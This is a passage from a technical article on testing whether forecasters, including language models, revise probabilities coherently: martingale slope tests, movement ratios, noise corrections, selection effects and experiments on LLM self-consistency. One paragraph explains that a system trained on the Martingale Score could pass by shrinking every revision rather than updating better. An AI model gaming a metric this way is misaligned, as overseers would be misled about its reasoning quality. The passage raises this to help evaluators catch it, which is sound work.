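new odds = (old odds)<sup>α</sup> × (strength of the evidence)<sup>β</sup>

Correct updating gives earlier opinion (α) and new evidence (β) a weight of 1 each. Overreacting to evidence (β above 1) and neglecting earlier opinion (α below 1) both produce too much movement, so the ratio cannot distinguish them. In a simulation with twenty pieces of evidence, a β of 1.25 gave a ratio of 1.27 and an α of 0.75 gave 2.44. Overweighting earlier opinion, the bias closest to entrenchment, was much harder to detect, since an α of 1.25 lowered the ratio only to 0.90.

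A calibration test would miss some of these faults. Augenblick and Rabin describe a person who interprets the latest piece of evidence correctly but forgets everything before it. This person is perfectly calibrated, but their probabilities keep swinging back and forth, which the movement test detects.

### Own expectations and observed data

The martingale property describes what the reasoner expects, and it holds in observed data only if those expectations match the world. In the earlier example of a hundred bills, the system conditionalized perfectly, but its average probability still fell from 30% to 20% because committees approved fewer bills than it expected. Augenblick and Rabin therefore assume that the starting probability matches the objective one, and He and colleagues assume in their derivation that the expected change is zero in the population from which the questions come.

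The next table applies the movement test to that system. Only the committees' behaviour differs between the rows.

| Share of bills approved | Average later probability | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| 40% | 30% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.07 | 0.03 | 2.33 |

The system updates correctly in all three rows, but it appears to underreact in the first and to overreact badly in the last. Random variation in the stated numbers can also make a rational system appear to overreact on both tests.

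If a test fails because forecasts of 30% for such bills reliably fall to 20%, the system can probably improve its first forecasts by lowering them. But no one can tell from the log whether to correct the first forecast or the response to news, and someone who changes the response could spoil an updating rule that was already right.

### What a record of beliefs can refute

Economists have worked out what can be proved from a record of beliefs under different assumptions. The most demanding assumption is that the reasoner knows how often each piece of evidence will turn up, and even then the only restriction is that the later probabilities must average to the earlier one. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) includes the converse result, that for any set of later beliefs averaging to the earlier one, some possible evidence would produce those beliefs. Moves to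 75% in 40% of cases and to 0% in the other 60% looked faultless on Thursday because they would have been correct responses to some other news.

Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, drops the assumption that the reasoner is right about the evidence. He imagines an analyst who can see the beliefs of a large group of identical reasoners before and after they receive information, without any measurement error. The analyst does not know what information they expected. Molavi proves that the beliefs are consistent with Bayes' rule, the formula behind conditionalization, if and only if some constant c exists such that

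average later probability of A ≤ c × earlier probability of A

for every event A. For a yes-or-no question, any starting probability strictly between 0% and 100% satisfies this, whatever happens next. The only thing that could refute the hypothesis is a move away from complete certainty.

A thousand forecasters can all start at 30% and all move to 60% without violating the martingale property, even though their average has doubled. On Monday, they might have thought there was a 50% chance of the news they later heard and a 50% chance of news that would rule the bill out. Their expected later probability was then 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 0% = 30%, as the property requires. The other news never came. *Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2025) describes this in terms of a "grain". The earlier belief has to be a mixture of the average later belief and some other belief, and the grain is the weight on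 the average later belief, here one half. If everyone had moved to 90%, the grain could be at most one third, so the forecasters would have to have given the news they all received at most a one-in-three chance. This kind of explanation becomes less believable as the move gets larger, but it remains possible.

*Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty* (Shmaya and Yariv, 2016) gives a condition that falls between these two cases. In laboratory experiments, researchers test a theory of updating together with whatever the subjects believe about the experiment. If those beliefs are unrestricted, "anything goes", including behaviour that looks like overconfidence or stubbornness. Molavi explains that the approach rules some behaviour out if the reasoner considers possible exactly the evidence that can really occur. The earlier probability then has to lie strictly between the lowest and highest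 later ones, unless the probability doesn't move at all. The thousand forecasters who all went from 30% to 60% would fail this condition, but the group would pass if even a few had dropped to 20%.

Molavi's theorem shows that a Bayesian with wrong expectations about the evidence can violate the martingale property in observed data to almost any degree. The theorem therefore does not support the claim for which He et al. cite Molavi's paper, that the property is "the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality". A positive Martingale Score can still identify forecasts that someone could improve, but it does not by itself show that a system departs from Bayes' rule.

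A test is stronger if the tester controls the evidence or asks the system how likely that evidence is. Shmaya and Yariv suggest that generating the information during the experiment can restrict what subjects believe about it. For example, a tester could draw coloured balls from an urn whose contents the system knows. For real questions, the tester can ask the system on Monday how likely it thinks an approval is. If it answers 40%, the tester can rule out the explanation that it really expected something else, at least if the stated number reflects the expectations that govern its updating.

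### Evidence drawn from the system's own predictions

The incoherence ratio of Reason and colleagues uses the system's own expectations throughout. In each round, the tester draws a possible piece of evidence from the system's predictions, updates the system on it, records the new prediction, and then returns the system to its original state. After many rounds, the tester compares the average later prediction with the present one. For a yes-or-no question, the ratio reduces to

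Ψ = (average later probability − present probability)² / variance of the later probabilities

The faulty system described earlier moves to 50% after an approval and 10% after a rejection, so its expected later probability is 26% instead of 30%. The variance of its later probability is 0.0384, so Ψ = 0.0016/0.0384, or about 0.042. A system that moved to 60% and 10% would score zero. Neither result depends on how often real committees approve bills.

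Dividing by the variance lets testers compare systems that move by different amounts, but a larger gap can then produce a smaller ratio. For example, a system that moves to 90% or 0% has a gap of six points, but its later probabilities are so spread out that Ψ is only 0.019. The gap, not the ratio, limits the sure loss in the betting argument. Randomness in the updates also lowers the ratio by adding to the variance, so Reason and colleagues offer a version that uses two updates on the same evidence to remove the random part. A system that never changes its probabilities scores zero by definition.

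For a language model asked about the bill, the tester would put each possible committee decision into the prompt and weight the model's answers by the probabilities of those decisions, 40% and 60%. Open-ended evidence, such as Thursday's news, is harder to test. The tester could have the model write the news, but the model may write more dramatic stories than its own probabilities imply, and the test would then measure how it writes stories. Each result also applies only to one question, one starting point and one kind of update.

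Reason and colleagues also test whether a system is exactly coherent. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and repeatedly bets that the next update will shift the prediction in the same direction as the average update so far. If the system is coherent, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching twenty dollars, so the tester can stop and reject coherence as soon as the gambler does. The test is conservative, and a system it does not reject may still be incoherent.

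The first test of the ratio used Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that assign probabilities to curves and update exactly by conditionalization. A sparse Gaussian process saves computation by summarizing the data with a few "inducing points", which makes its updates approximate. The exact model scored zero. When the sparse model kept the same points during an update, its ratio fell from 0.124 with ten points to 0.012 with twenty-four. When it chose new points during the update, its ratio fell from 1.16 with ten points to almost zero as points were added. With ten points, the two versions were equally accurate after updating, although the one that chose new points was about nine times as incoherent by this measure.

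On real tables of data, a Bayesian design did not guarantee coherence. BART, a Bayesian method that combines many decision trees, had a median ratio of 0.71 on the regression datasets, between two methods with no Bayesian basis, nearest neighbours at 0.47 and CatBoost at 0.90. Much of BART's incoherence came from random sampling, since rerunning the sampler on unchanged data produced about as large a discrepancy as updating did. A simple form of logistic regression, which uses only the best-fitting parameters, had a median below 0.01 on the classification datasets. Accuracy did not guarantee coherence either, since the TabPFN models were accurate but incoherent.

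The remaining experiments again concern which data to collect next. One standard formula picks the data expected to reduce uncertainty most, starting from the model's present prediction. Another starts from the average of its expected later predictions. The two starting points differ only if the model is incoherent. Reason and colleagues tested both formulas on a regression model whose approximation ignores correlations between its parameters. They measured how much higher its loss was than with data chosen by an exact Bayesian model, in nats, the unit of a logarithmic accuracy score. With the first formula, the extra loss averaged 0.270 nats, which was worse than the 0.156 from picking data at random. With the second, it was only 0.008. Both formulas were used with the same model, so the larger loss in this experiment came from the model's inconsistency.

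They then compared eight approximate models on 1,000 simulated classification problems. The two formulas chose different data in 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model. Models with higher ratios generally had more distorted formulas, with an average rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would be perfect agreement in ranking). But the ratio did not predict the loss from a changed decision, which depended mainly on accuracy. Across all disagreements, the rank correlation between the ratio and the loss was 0.01. Two models had almost the same ratio, about 0.010, yet one lost an average of 0.030 nats per disagreement and the other 0.0035. The first formula made the better choice in 37% to 49% of disagreements, so an operator who finds a high ratio still needs outcome data to learn whether it makes the system's decisions worse.

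## When a test marks correct updating as an error

A system can revise its probabilities perfectly and still fail a cross-time check. The slope test (the Martingale Score) measures how far changes depend on the starting probability, and the movement test compares squared changes with the fall in uncertainty. Both tests rely on four assumptions: the probability readings are exact, the starting probabilities are right on average, questions are sampled regardless of their outcome, and each question stays the same. If any of these fails, a test can flag correct updating as an error, and sometimes it can miss a real error.

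### Noise in the readings

A language model asked the same question twice, with the same evidence, may give two different probabilities. If one estimate is ten points too high by chance, the next will on average be ten points lower, even though nothing about the system has changed. High estimates therefore tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, which the slope test counts as overreaction.

Mattias Akke, Soojung Yang and colleagues calculate the size of this effect in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*. Let V be the variance of the true credences across questions, σ² the variance of the noise in each reading, and C the covariance between the true starting credence and the true change. In a large sample, the measured slope is then

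(C − σ²) / (V + σ²)

For a perfect updater, C is zero. If V is 0.04 and σ² is 0.01, a typical credence lies 20 points from the average and a typical reading is off by 10 points. The perfect updater's measured slope is then −0.01/0.05 = −0.2. The same noise can hide real entrenchment, because a system with a true slope of +0.25 has a C of 0.01 and so a measured slope of zero.

Noise also adds 2σ² to the movement in every step, while the average fall in uncertainty stays the same. In the bill example, movement and the fall in uncertainty both average 0.06 without noise. Noise at this level raises average movement to 0.08 and the ratio to 1.33. The extra movement accumulates with each reading, so a system will look more erratic if the operator asks it daily instead of weekly.

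To correct the slope, Akke and colleagues use a third reading. Suppose the system answers on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and the tester wants to know whether Wednesday's credence predicts the change by Friday. Wednesday's noise affects both the starting value and the change, which is what causes the bias. Monday's reading shares no noise with either, so it can stand in for Wednesday's:

corrected slope = Cov(Friday − Wednesday, Monday) / Cov(Wednesday, Monday)

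The correction to the movement test uses pairs of successive changes to estimate the noise. Wednesday's noise adds to one change and subtracts the same amount from the next, so for a perfect updater the product of the two changes averages −σ². Multiplying that average by −2 gives the amount to subtract from each step. After this subtraction, a perfect updater scores zero.

The correction was tested on 300 simulated runs of an exactly Bayesian agent, with noise set to match the estimate for real models. It changed the slope from −0.035 to 0.002 and excess movement per step from 0.024 to −0.001. Chance could explain the remaining differences from zero. Without the correction, both measures would have led to a rational agent being labelled as overreacting.

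The corrections assume that the noise averages zero at every credence and is independent from one reading to the next. The first assumption is only approximate near 0% and 100%, where errors can go far in only one direction. The second is doubtful within a single conversation, where the model sees its previous answer and may carry part of an error forward. The movement correction also removes some real faults. If a system overreacts on Wednesday and reverses itself on Friday, its changes look like noise in the log. Asking several times on Wednesday would distinguish the two, since an overreaction would show up in most of the answers.

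Noise does not explain every failed test. Augenblick and Rabin simulated a Bayesian who started at 50% and updated on twenty pieces of evidence, and they added random noise to each reported credence. With enough noise to spread 95% of reports over a 10-point band at a credence of 50%, the ratio of movement to the fall in uncertainty was 1.022, and with a 20-point band it was 1.084. The band would have to be almost 50 points wide to explain the ratio of 1.2 among their human forecasters, and they consider that implausible. Rounding to the nearest 5% moved the ratio slightly up or down, depending on the strength of the evidence. Noise that is independent between readings also cannot explain the mostly positive slopes that He and colleagues found with the uncorrected test, because it pushes the slope down.

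The simplest way to control for the noise is to ask several times at each date and average the answers. Averaging four answers reduces the noise variance in the example from 0.01 to 0.0025 and changes the false slope from −0.2 to about −0.06. But users usually see one answer, and for them the noise is a real defect that adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score. Augenblick and Rabin similarly suggest that people's large random swings may be changes in what they really believe.

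### Starting probabilities that were wrong

Suppose a system puts half of its claims at 40% and half at 60%, and that 30% of the first group and 70% of the second come true. When it learns the outcomes, it moves each claim to 0% or 100%, which is the only correct response. The average change is −10 points in the first group and +10 in the second. The starting probabilities are 20 points apart, so the slope of the change against the starting probability is 20/20 = +1. This looks like extreme entrenchment, but the actual fault is that the first forecasts were too close to 50%.

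Forecasts that are too bold produce a negative slope instead. If claims given 20% and 80% come true 35% and 65% of the time, the average changes are +15 and −15 points, and the slope is −30/60 = −0.5. When the second reading is the outcome itself, the slope test is a calibration test of the first reading.

The movement test is less sensitive to wrong starting probabilities near 50%. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, a Bayesian started at 60% when 50% was correct. With 100 sequences of beliefs per sample, the movement test rejected only 6% of samples, about its normal rate of false alarms. A simple test of whether the average change was zero rejected 52%. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that this insensitivity may be an advantage for researchers who care more about flawed reasoning than about bad starting points.

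A system can also start from the right probabilities but be wrong about its sources. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) analyses a reasoner who gives only partial weight to the official description of a source. With two possible reports, its average drift is the product of three quantities:

- its degree of distrust
- the gap between how often the source really gives the first report and how often it would do so if the distrust were justified
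- the gap between the credences that the two reports lead to

Suppose a news source is right 90% of the time, but the system thinks it equally likely that the source is only guessing, so it treats the reports as 70% reliable. A favourable report moves a claim from 30% to 50%, and an unfavourable one moves it to about 16%. Favourable reports arrive 34% of the time, so the average later credence is about 27%. By symmetry, claims that start at 70% rise to an average of about 73%. The slope of the change in credence against the starting credence is +0.14, which looks like mild entrenchment, although each update was correct given what the system believed about the source.

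The system could not have predicted this drift, because it did not question its model of the source. *Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics* (2024) explains that an outsider who starts with the same beliefs but uses all the information correctly expects the drift.

A tester can control for both problems by judging each update against the system's own starting point. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) does this with human subjects. It computes the Bayesian answer from the probability each subject reported rather than the true one, since the two may differ, and measures overreaction as the distance from that answer. For an AI system, the tester also needs to ask the system in advance how reliable it thinks the source is. Calibration is then a separate issue. An operator who wants to correct the starting probabilities should estimate the correction on other questions, so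 that the same outcomes aren't used both to set the correction and to test it.

### Deadlines and quiet months

Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening within a year, and its chance of happening in any given month stays the same until it happens. The chance of a year without the event is 70%, so the chance of six months without it is the square root of 0.7, or about 84%. If the first six months pass without the event, the probability that it will happen by the end of the year is about 16%.

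A rule against changing without news would mark this fall as an error. But the quiet months are evidence, and a system that still says 30% in July has ignored them. The expected change is nevertheless zero, because there was a 16% chance that the event would happen in the first half of the year and take the probability to 100%:

0.163 × 100% + 0.837 × 16.3% = 30%

Most such forecasts drift down and a few jump up, so a test's result depends on which questions are still in the log.

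| Questions kept after six months | Share of all questions | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0 |
| Only those where the event has happened | 16% | +70 points |
| Only those still open | 84% | −14 points |

A log can easily end up with only open questions, since people stop asking about an event once it has happened. The two tests then give contradictory results. Among open questions, probabilities that started at 30% have fallen by 13.7 points and those that started at 10% by 4.9. The resulting slope of −0.44 suggests overreaction. If the log contains equal numbers of each, movement is less than a fifth of the fall in uncertainty, which suggests underreaction. Adding a final reading of 100% for every event that has happened removes both false alarms.

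Even a complete log can mislead if it is small. Suppose a system tracks ten independent events, each with a 5% chance of happening within a year. There is a 60% chance that none of them happens, in which case all 120 monthly changes are downward. On an ordinary significance test, this would look like overwhelming evidence of bias. The politician who wins unless he commits a gaffe is the opposite case, because his probability of winning usually rises. Such cases are one reason Augenblick and Rabin set a minimum of 3 for total movement, compared with about 0.002 for the ten events.

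A constant rate doesn't suit every question. If the legislature will vote on a bill in November, a quiet summer provides little evidence about the outcome, and a steady 30% may be right. Before judging the drift, the tester should ask the system when it expects the event to happen, if it happens at all.

### Questions chosen after the outcome

Deadlines cause a similar problem when testers choose the questions after the outcomes are known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examines tests that ask a model about past events as if they were still to come. One set contained only questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. A question such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036 could be in that set only if the answer was yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in that set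 had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of those in another set were trivial for anyone who knew when they had resolved.

Writing questions from old news reports has a similar effect, because the news covers events that happen far more than events that don't. Suppose a sample includes every claim that came true but only a third of those that did not. Even if the system is perfectly calibrated, 25% of the sampled claims it rated at 10% come true, as do 56% of those it rated at 30%. The average changes are +15 and +26 points, so the slope of the change against the stated probability is +0.56. Claims rated at 70% rise by 17.5 points and those rated at 90% by 6.4, which gives a slope of −0.55. The same selection rule can therefore make a perfectly calibrated system look entrenched on unlikely events and prone to overreaction on likely ones.

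An operator can make this mistake even when users write the questions. Users tend to ask about a bill again after something dramatic has happened to it, so a log of repeated questions contains too many large changes in probability. Augenblick and Rabin had to choose one contract from each sporting event in their betting data. They chose it by its opening odds, noting that choosing the contract with the highest final trading volume would have been wrong because volume may be correlated with movement in the odds.

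Testers can control for this by fixing the list of questions and the dates of the readings in advance. For tests on past events, Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which the tester could by now confirm any possible answer. This rule excludes the question about Sudan until 2036 but allows one about whether a civil war began before the end of 2023.

### How the evidence reached the system

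In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and shows a goat. If we learned only that the car is not behind door 3, doors 1 and 2 would each have a 50% chance. But the host always opens one of the other doors and never reveals the car. If the car is behind door 1, he opens door 3 half the time, assuming he chooses at random. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. Multiplying these probabilities by each door's initial probability of 1/3 gives weights of 1/6 for door 1 and 1/3 for door 2, so their chances are 33% and 67%.

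Suppose a tester has logged the evidence as "not door 3" and expects 50% for each remaining door. A system that reasons correctly keeps door 1 at 33% and raises door 2 from 33% to 67%. To the tester, it seems to have ignored the evidence when updating door 1 and overreacted to it when updating door 2.

Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, explain that being told something can carry more information than the bare fact that it is true. They use a theorem of Gill, van der Laan and Robins, which shows that the bare fact is enough exactly when every possibility compatible with the report was equally likely to produce it. Monty Hall violates this condition because he opens door 3 with probability one half if the car is behind the contestant's door, and with certainty if it is behind the other closed door. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) also attributes the mistake to a list of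 possibilities that leaves out how the evidence was selected, not to conditionalization.

Evidence about legislation often comes from people with a stake in it. Suppose a bill needs the votes of two undecided committee members, and each independently has a 50% chance of supporting it, so the system starts at 25%. An advocate who knows how both will vote always names one supporter if there is one, and she names member A. If she chooses at random when both support the bill, the system should move to (0.25 × 0.5) / (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1), or 33%, because she might have named B instead. A tester who logged only "A supports the bill" would expect 50% and wrongly conclude that the system had not moved far enough.

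The correct probability depends on the advocate's habits. If she always names B when she can, then naming A shows that B is opposed, and the probability falls to zero. If she always names A when she can, the probability is 50%. The log therefore needs to record who supplied each piece of evidence and what else they could have supplied. When nobody knows how the evidence was selected, a tester can work out a range, here from 0% to 50%, and count only answers outside it as errors. *Robust Probability Updating* proposes update rules for such situations.

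### A question that changed

Sometimes the question changes between the two readings. Suppose a forecasting site first asks whether each of several bills will become law this year, then adds that the law must also take effect this year. If 80% of new laws take effect the same year, whatever the bill's starting probability, a system should multiply each probability by 0.8. Its 30% forecasts fall by 6 points and its 60% forecasts by 12, so the slope is −0.2. If the site instead loosens the rule, so that a fifth of the failures would count as successes, each probability rises by a fifth of its distance from 100%. The low forecasts then rise most, and the slope is again −0.2, as in the noise example.

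A question can change even if its text stays the same. "Will this happen in the next six months?" refers to one period in January and another in June. If the event occurs at a constant rate, the correct probability is the same both times, whereas with a fixed deadline it falls as the deadline approaches. The data used to resolve a question can also change. Paleka and colleagues mention that in 2002 Enron drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and that many databases no longer contain the original figures. Someone who now checks an old forecast of Enron's earnings may be comparing it with a number that did not exist when the question was due to resolve.

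An operator should store the full wording, deadline and data source with every forecast. If any of them changes, the system should answer the old and new versions of the question at the same time. The difference between those two answers shows the effect of the change, and the operator can then compare the system's earlier and current answers to the old version.

### Faults that the tests miss

A system that always repeats its first number scores zero on the slope test, because its probability never changes. It also scores zero on the movement test if the outcome is left out, because its uncertainty doesn't change either. Even with the outcome included, it can pass by repeating the historical rate, although in the bill example its expected Brier score is then 0.21 instead of 0.15.

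Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, show why including the outcome doesn't help here. They call a sequence of forecasts calibrated if each one matches the frequency of the outcomes, given all the forecasts so far. They prove that a sequence is calibrated exactly when the sequence, with the outcome added at the end, is a martingale. A forecaster can meet this condition using only part of the available information, as long as it keeps using whatever it used before. In a similar baseball example from Augenblick and Rabin, an algorithm can pass if it always ignores which team is playing at home, but may fail if it uses the score history and later forgets it. These tests can therefore detect that a system has forgotten evidence it once used, but not that it has ignored some evidence throughout.

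A system that moves only halfway can also pass the test for a while. Suppose it goes from 30% to 45% after an approval and to 20% after a rejection, when the right answers are 60% and 10%. Its average forecast on Thursday is still 30%. Wilkinson and Ferro describe forecasters who do this, averaging their previous forecast with the best one they could make now because they are reluctant to change too much. The fault shows up when the next revision tends to continue in the same direction, or when 60% of the claims it put at 45% come true.

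This matters if developers train a system to score well on such tests. If a system makes only a fraction k of each revision, its slope is multiplied by k. So is the difference between movement and the fall in uncertainty in any one step, because (2p − 1)(p − p′) is proportional to the size of the change. A system with a slope of 0.2 could reduce it to 0.02 by making only a tenth of each revision, without interpreting the evidence any better. He et al. suggest using the Martingale Score as a training objective and checking whether the Brier score also improves. That check is essential because a developer who looked only at the Martingale Score could not distinguish better updating from a refusal to update.

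Faults can also cancel out when a tester pools the data. In the sports betting data, Augenblick and Rabin found that movement and the fall in uncertainty were nearly equal over whole games, although prices overreacted early and underreacted later. Reporting results separately for early and late readings would reveal these faults.

### Judging one changed forecast

Suppose a system said on Monday that a bill had a 30% chance of passing, and on Thursday said 60%. The operator should first rule out the simplest explanations, which are that the question or the model has changed. If either has, the later comparisons mean little.

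1. Compare the wording, deadline and resolution rules. If they differ, ask both versions now and set aside the part of the change that comes from the wording.
2. Check whether the same model version gave both answers, and what each session could see. If a document dropped out or the model changed, rerun the forecasts with matching evidence.
3. Repeat both readings. If single answers are typically off by 10 points, the difference between two of them is typically off by about 14, so a move from 30% to 40% needs no explanation. With averages of ten answers on each day, the typical error in the difference is about 4.5 points, and a move from 30% to 60% clearly does.
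4. List everything the system learned in between, including how much time passed without the event, who supplied each piece of evidence and why.
5. Work out where Monday's probabilities would lead. If the system gave the bill 60% on the supposition of an approval, and the approval is all it learned, Thursday's answer is correct by Monday's standards. If it never stated that conditional probability, add the approval to Monday's evidence and ask Monday's version of the model for a forecast.
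6. If Thursday's answer still does not fit, look for a mistake on Monday, a possibility the system had overlooked, or extra time to think. Any of these can justify withdrawing Monday's number. If none applies, the two answers are inconsistent, and the evidence has to settle which one to correct.

A single outcome does little to show whether a model updated correctly. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) compares a model that moves from 70% to 30% with one that said 30% all along. If the event doesn't happen, the first model's Brier scores are 0.49 and 0.09, while the second scores 0.09 both times. The second may have accounted for something the first missed, or it may have been lucky while the first responded correctly to news. A fair comparison needs many questions, and both models should have had the same information at each date.

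### Judging a set of forecasts

With several hundred forecasts, the order of the steps matters for a different reason. Some steps can't be done once the outcomes are known.

1. Fix the questions, the reading dates and the rules for leaving anything out before the outcomes are known. Keep every question in the sample after it resolves, with a final reading of 0% or 100%.
2. Ask the system in advance about the evidence it expects, such as how likely an approval is and how reliable it considers its sources. Without these answers, nobody can later separate a bad response to news from a wrong expectation about it.
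3. Take readings on at least three dates and repeat some of them on the same day. The repeats measure the noise, and the third date makes the slope correction possible.
4. Check the calibration of the first readings. If claims at 40% come true 30% of the time, count that as one fault in the starting point, not as a second fault in the updating.
5. Plot the average change against the starting probability, separately for early and late readings. Then calculate the corrected slope and the movement statistics. Treat each question as one observation, because twelve monthly readings of the same bill are not twelve independent pieces of evidence.
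6. Compare the accuracy of the later readings with that of the first ones on the same questions.

Wilkinson and Ferro's test can supplement the fifth step. For each question, the tester draws a simulated outcome from the later forecast, so a later forecast of 60% has a 60% chance of producing a "yes". Among all questions that started at 30%, about 30% of the simulated outcomes should be "yes". This turns a comparison across time into an ordinary calibration test, without waiting for the real outcomes. In the full version, the tester converts each simulated outcome into a number between 0 and 1. For a starting forecast of 30%, a "no" becomes a random number between 0 and 0.7, and a "yes" becomes a random number between 0.7 and 1. If the sequence is calibrated, these numbers are evenly spread and independent of one another. A wrong starting point or noisy readings can still cause a failure,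 so the earlier steps remain necessary.

The last step can expose a system that never changes its numbers. If its later forecasts are no more accurate than its first ones, either no useful evidence arrived or the system did not use it. The operator can find out which by adding evidence that clearly matters, such as the committee's decision, and asking again.

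## Experiments on how language models revise their probabilities

A log of forecasts rarely shows why a probability changed. In an experiment, researchers control what a model sees between two answers and can hide its first answer from it. The results depend on the models tested, and many of these experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025.

### Hiding a model's first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked language models which of two latitudes was correct for a given city. A second prompt then offered advice and asked for a final answer. In half of the trials this prompt showed the model's first answer, and in the other half it showed "xx" instead.

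The researchers invented the advice and attributed it to another language model with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. They made it agree with the first answer, contradict it, or be neutral, with "xx" in place of the adviser's answer too. Neutral advice carries no information, so if the first answer is also hidden, any change must come from chance in text generation or from the altered wording. This condition serves as the baseline.

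The main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions in every condition. The table gives the share of answers it changed. The 12% is calculated from the averages rather than reported directly.

| Advice | First answer shown | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the first answer | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Neutral | 0% | about 12% |
| Agrees with the first answer | 0% | near 0% |
| Average | 13.1% | 32.5% |

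Kumaran and colleagues measured the model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the two options, adjusted to match its accuracy. With neutral advice, the model's final confidence in its first answer was almost exactly right on average if that answer was hidden, and 21 points too high if it was shown. A check that compared only the model's answers over time would have given it a perfect score in the second case, because it never changed its answer, even though its confidence had risen without any new evidence.

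Further experiments tested possible explanations for the effect. One explanation was that the model simply copied the answer it saw. The researchers asked it which of two numbers was even and replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. It changed the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its own displayed answer 8.8% of the time, so its answers still depended on the question. Another explanation was that text in the prompt outweighs knowledge from training. But the effect also appeared with invented cities whose latitudes were all in the prompt, where the model changed 17.2% of displayed answers and 33.2% of hidden ones.

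In the third experiment, the researchers told the model that the first answer came from a different language model of similar size. The effect disappeared, and the model changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model favours consistency with itself and isn't just anchored to any answer it sees. They also suggest that it treats its own answer as a stand-in for the evidence that produced it.

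Giving extra weight to one's own earlier answer would make sense for a person who has forgotten the evidence, as in Christensen's example of the populations of India and the United States. But Gemma 3 12B still had the question and the same trained parameters, so it could learn almost nothing new from its earlier answer. Another model's answer would have been more informative, yet Gemma gave extra weight only to its own.

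Irrelevant numbers in a prompt can also pull a model's answer towards them. In tests of seven models, *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that more reasoning did not reduce this anchoring. An instruction to restate every number before answering reduced it slightly on all five test items, though the result fell just short of statistical significance.

### Too much weight on contrary advice

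Gemma 3 12B was also too easily swayed by disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% confident in an answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time contradicts it. By Bayes' theorem, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

When the model's first answer was hidden, contradiction lowered its confidence on average 2.6 times as far as the theorem required. In this example, its confidence would fall to about 37%, and it would switch answers. Its response to agreement was nearly correct, at 1.1 times the required change. When the answer was shown, the model still overweighted contradiction by a factor of 2, after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing its own answer.

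On a question with two options, an adviser who is right 50% of the time is no better than a coin toss and should have no influence. Yet when the model couldn't see its first answer, it changed that answer more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above 77%. For advisers who were right 60% and 70% of the time, this threshold rose to 92% and 96%, whereas a Bayesian would switch only if its initial confidence was below 60% and 70%, respectively.

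Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential, but they did not test models without such training. They also note that deference alone would make a model overweight agreement as well as disagreement. GPT-4o held on to answers it could see and overweighted disagreement. OpenAI's o1-preview also held on to visible answers, but the researchers could not measure its overweighting because they had no access to its internal probabilities. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and a quiz with two options differs greatly from a forecast about a bill.

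### Confidence and commitment

In a 2026 experiment, Kumaran asked language models how confident they were in an answer before telling them that they could either show it or abstain. Their stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct.

The models without extended reasoning were Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. When they rated their confidence on a scale of ten labelled levels, the ratings predicted the choice better than they predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 on a measure that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. The median difference for the network's own probability was 0.02.

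This difference could arise even if stated confidence were only a rough estimate of correctness. If a model shows an answer whenever its confidence passes some threshold, its confidence will predict the choice very well, even if it predicts correctness poorly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the network's own probability could account for. The rest still predicted the choice but barely predicted correctness. Stated confidence also predicted the choice better than correctness in four reasoning models, including Gemini Flash 3 preview and Kimi K2 Think. Kumaran could shift Gemma 4's later choices by altering internal activity associated with stated confidence.

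If a model gives a probability of 90% on both Monday and Thursday, the unchanged number may therefore reflect a consistent tendency to keep its answer more than a consistent assessment of the evidence. One limitation of the experiment is that the models could see their own answers when they chose, which can itself strengthen that tendency.

### Reasoning alone and reasoning with data

He and colleagues applied their slope test to six models released by spring 2025. The models forecast events from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket, judged opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and predicted whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper. Each model reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of itself. The researchers told it to question its existing view, told it to argue only for that view, or gave it no instruction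 about the view.

Of the 54 chain-of-thought setups, 51 had positive slopes, which indicate entrenchment, and 48 of those slopes were statistically distinguishable from zero. The three negative slopes all came from setups where models predicted paper acceptances and were told to argue only for the existing view. This is surprising because that instruction should have produced the most entrenchment.

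The slopes were small, averaging 0.037 in forecasting, 0.086 for paper acceptances and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. In forecasting, a starting belief ten points higher went with an extra rise of about 0.4 points per reasoning step, although this can add up over many steps. Telling models to question their own views made almost no difference. In debates about forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative, but none was distinguishable from zero.

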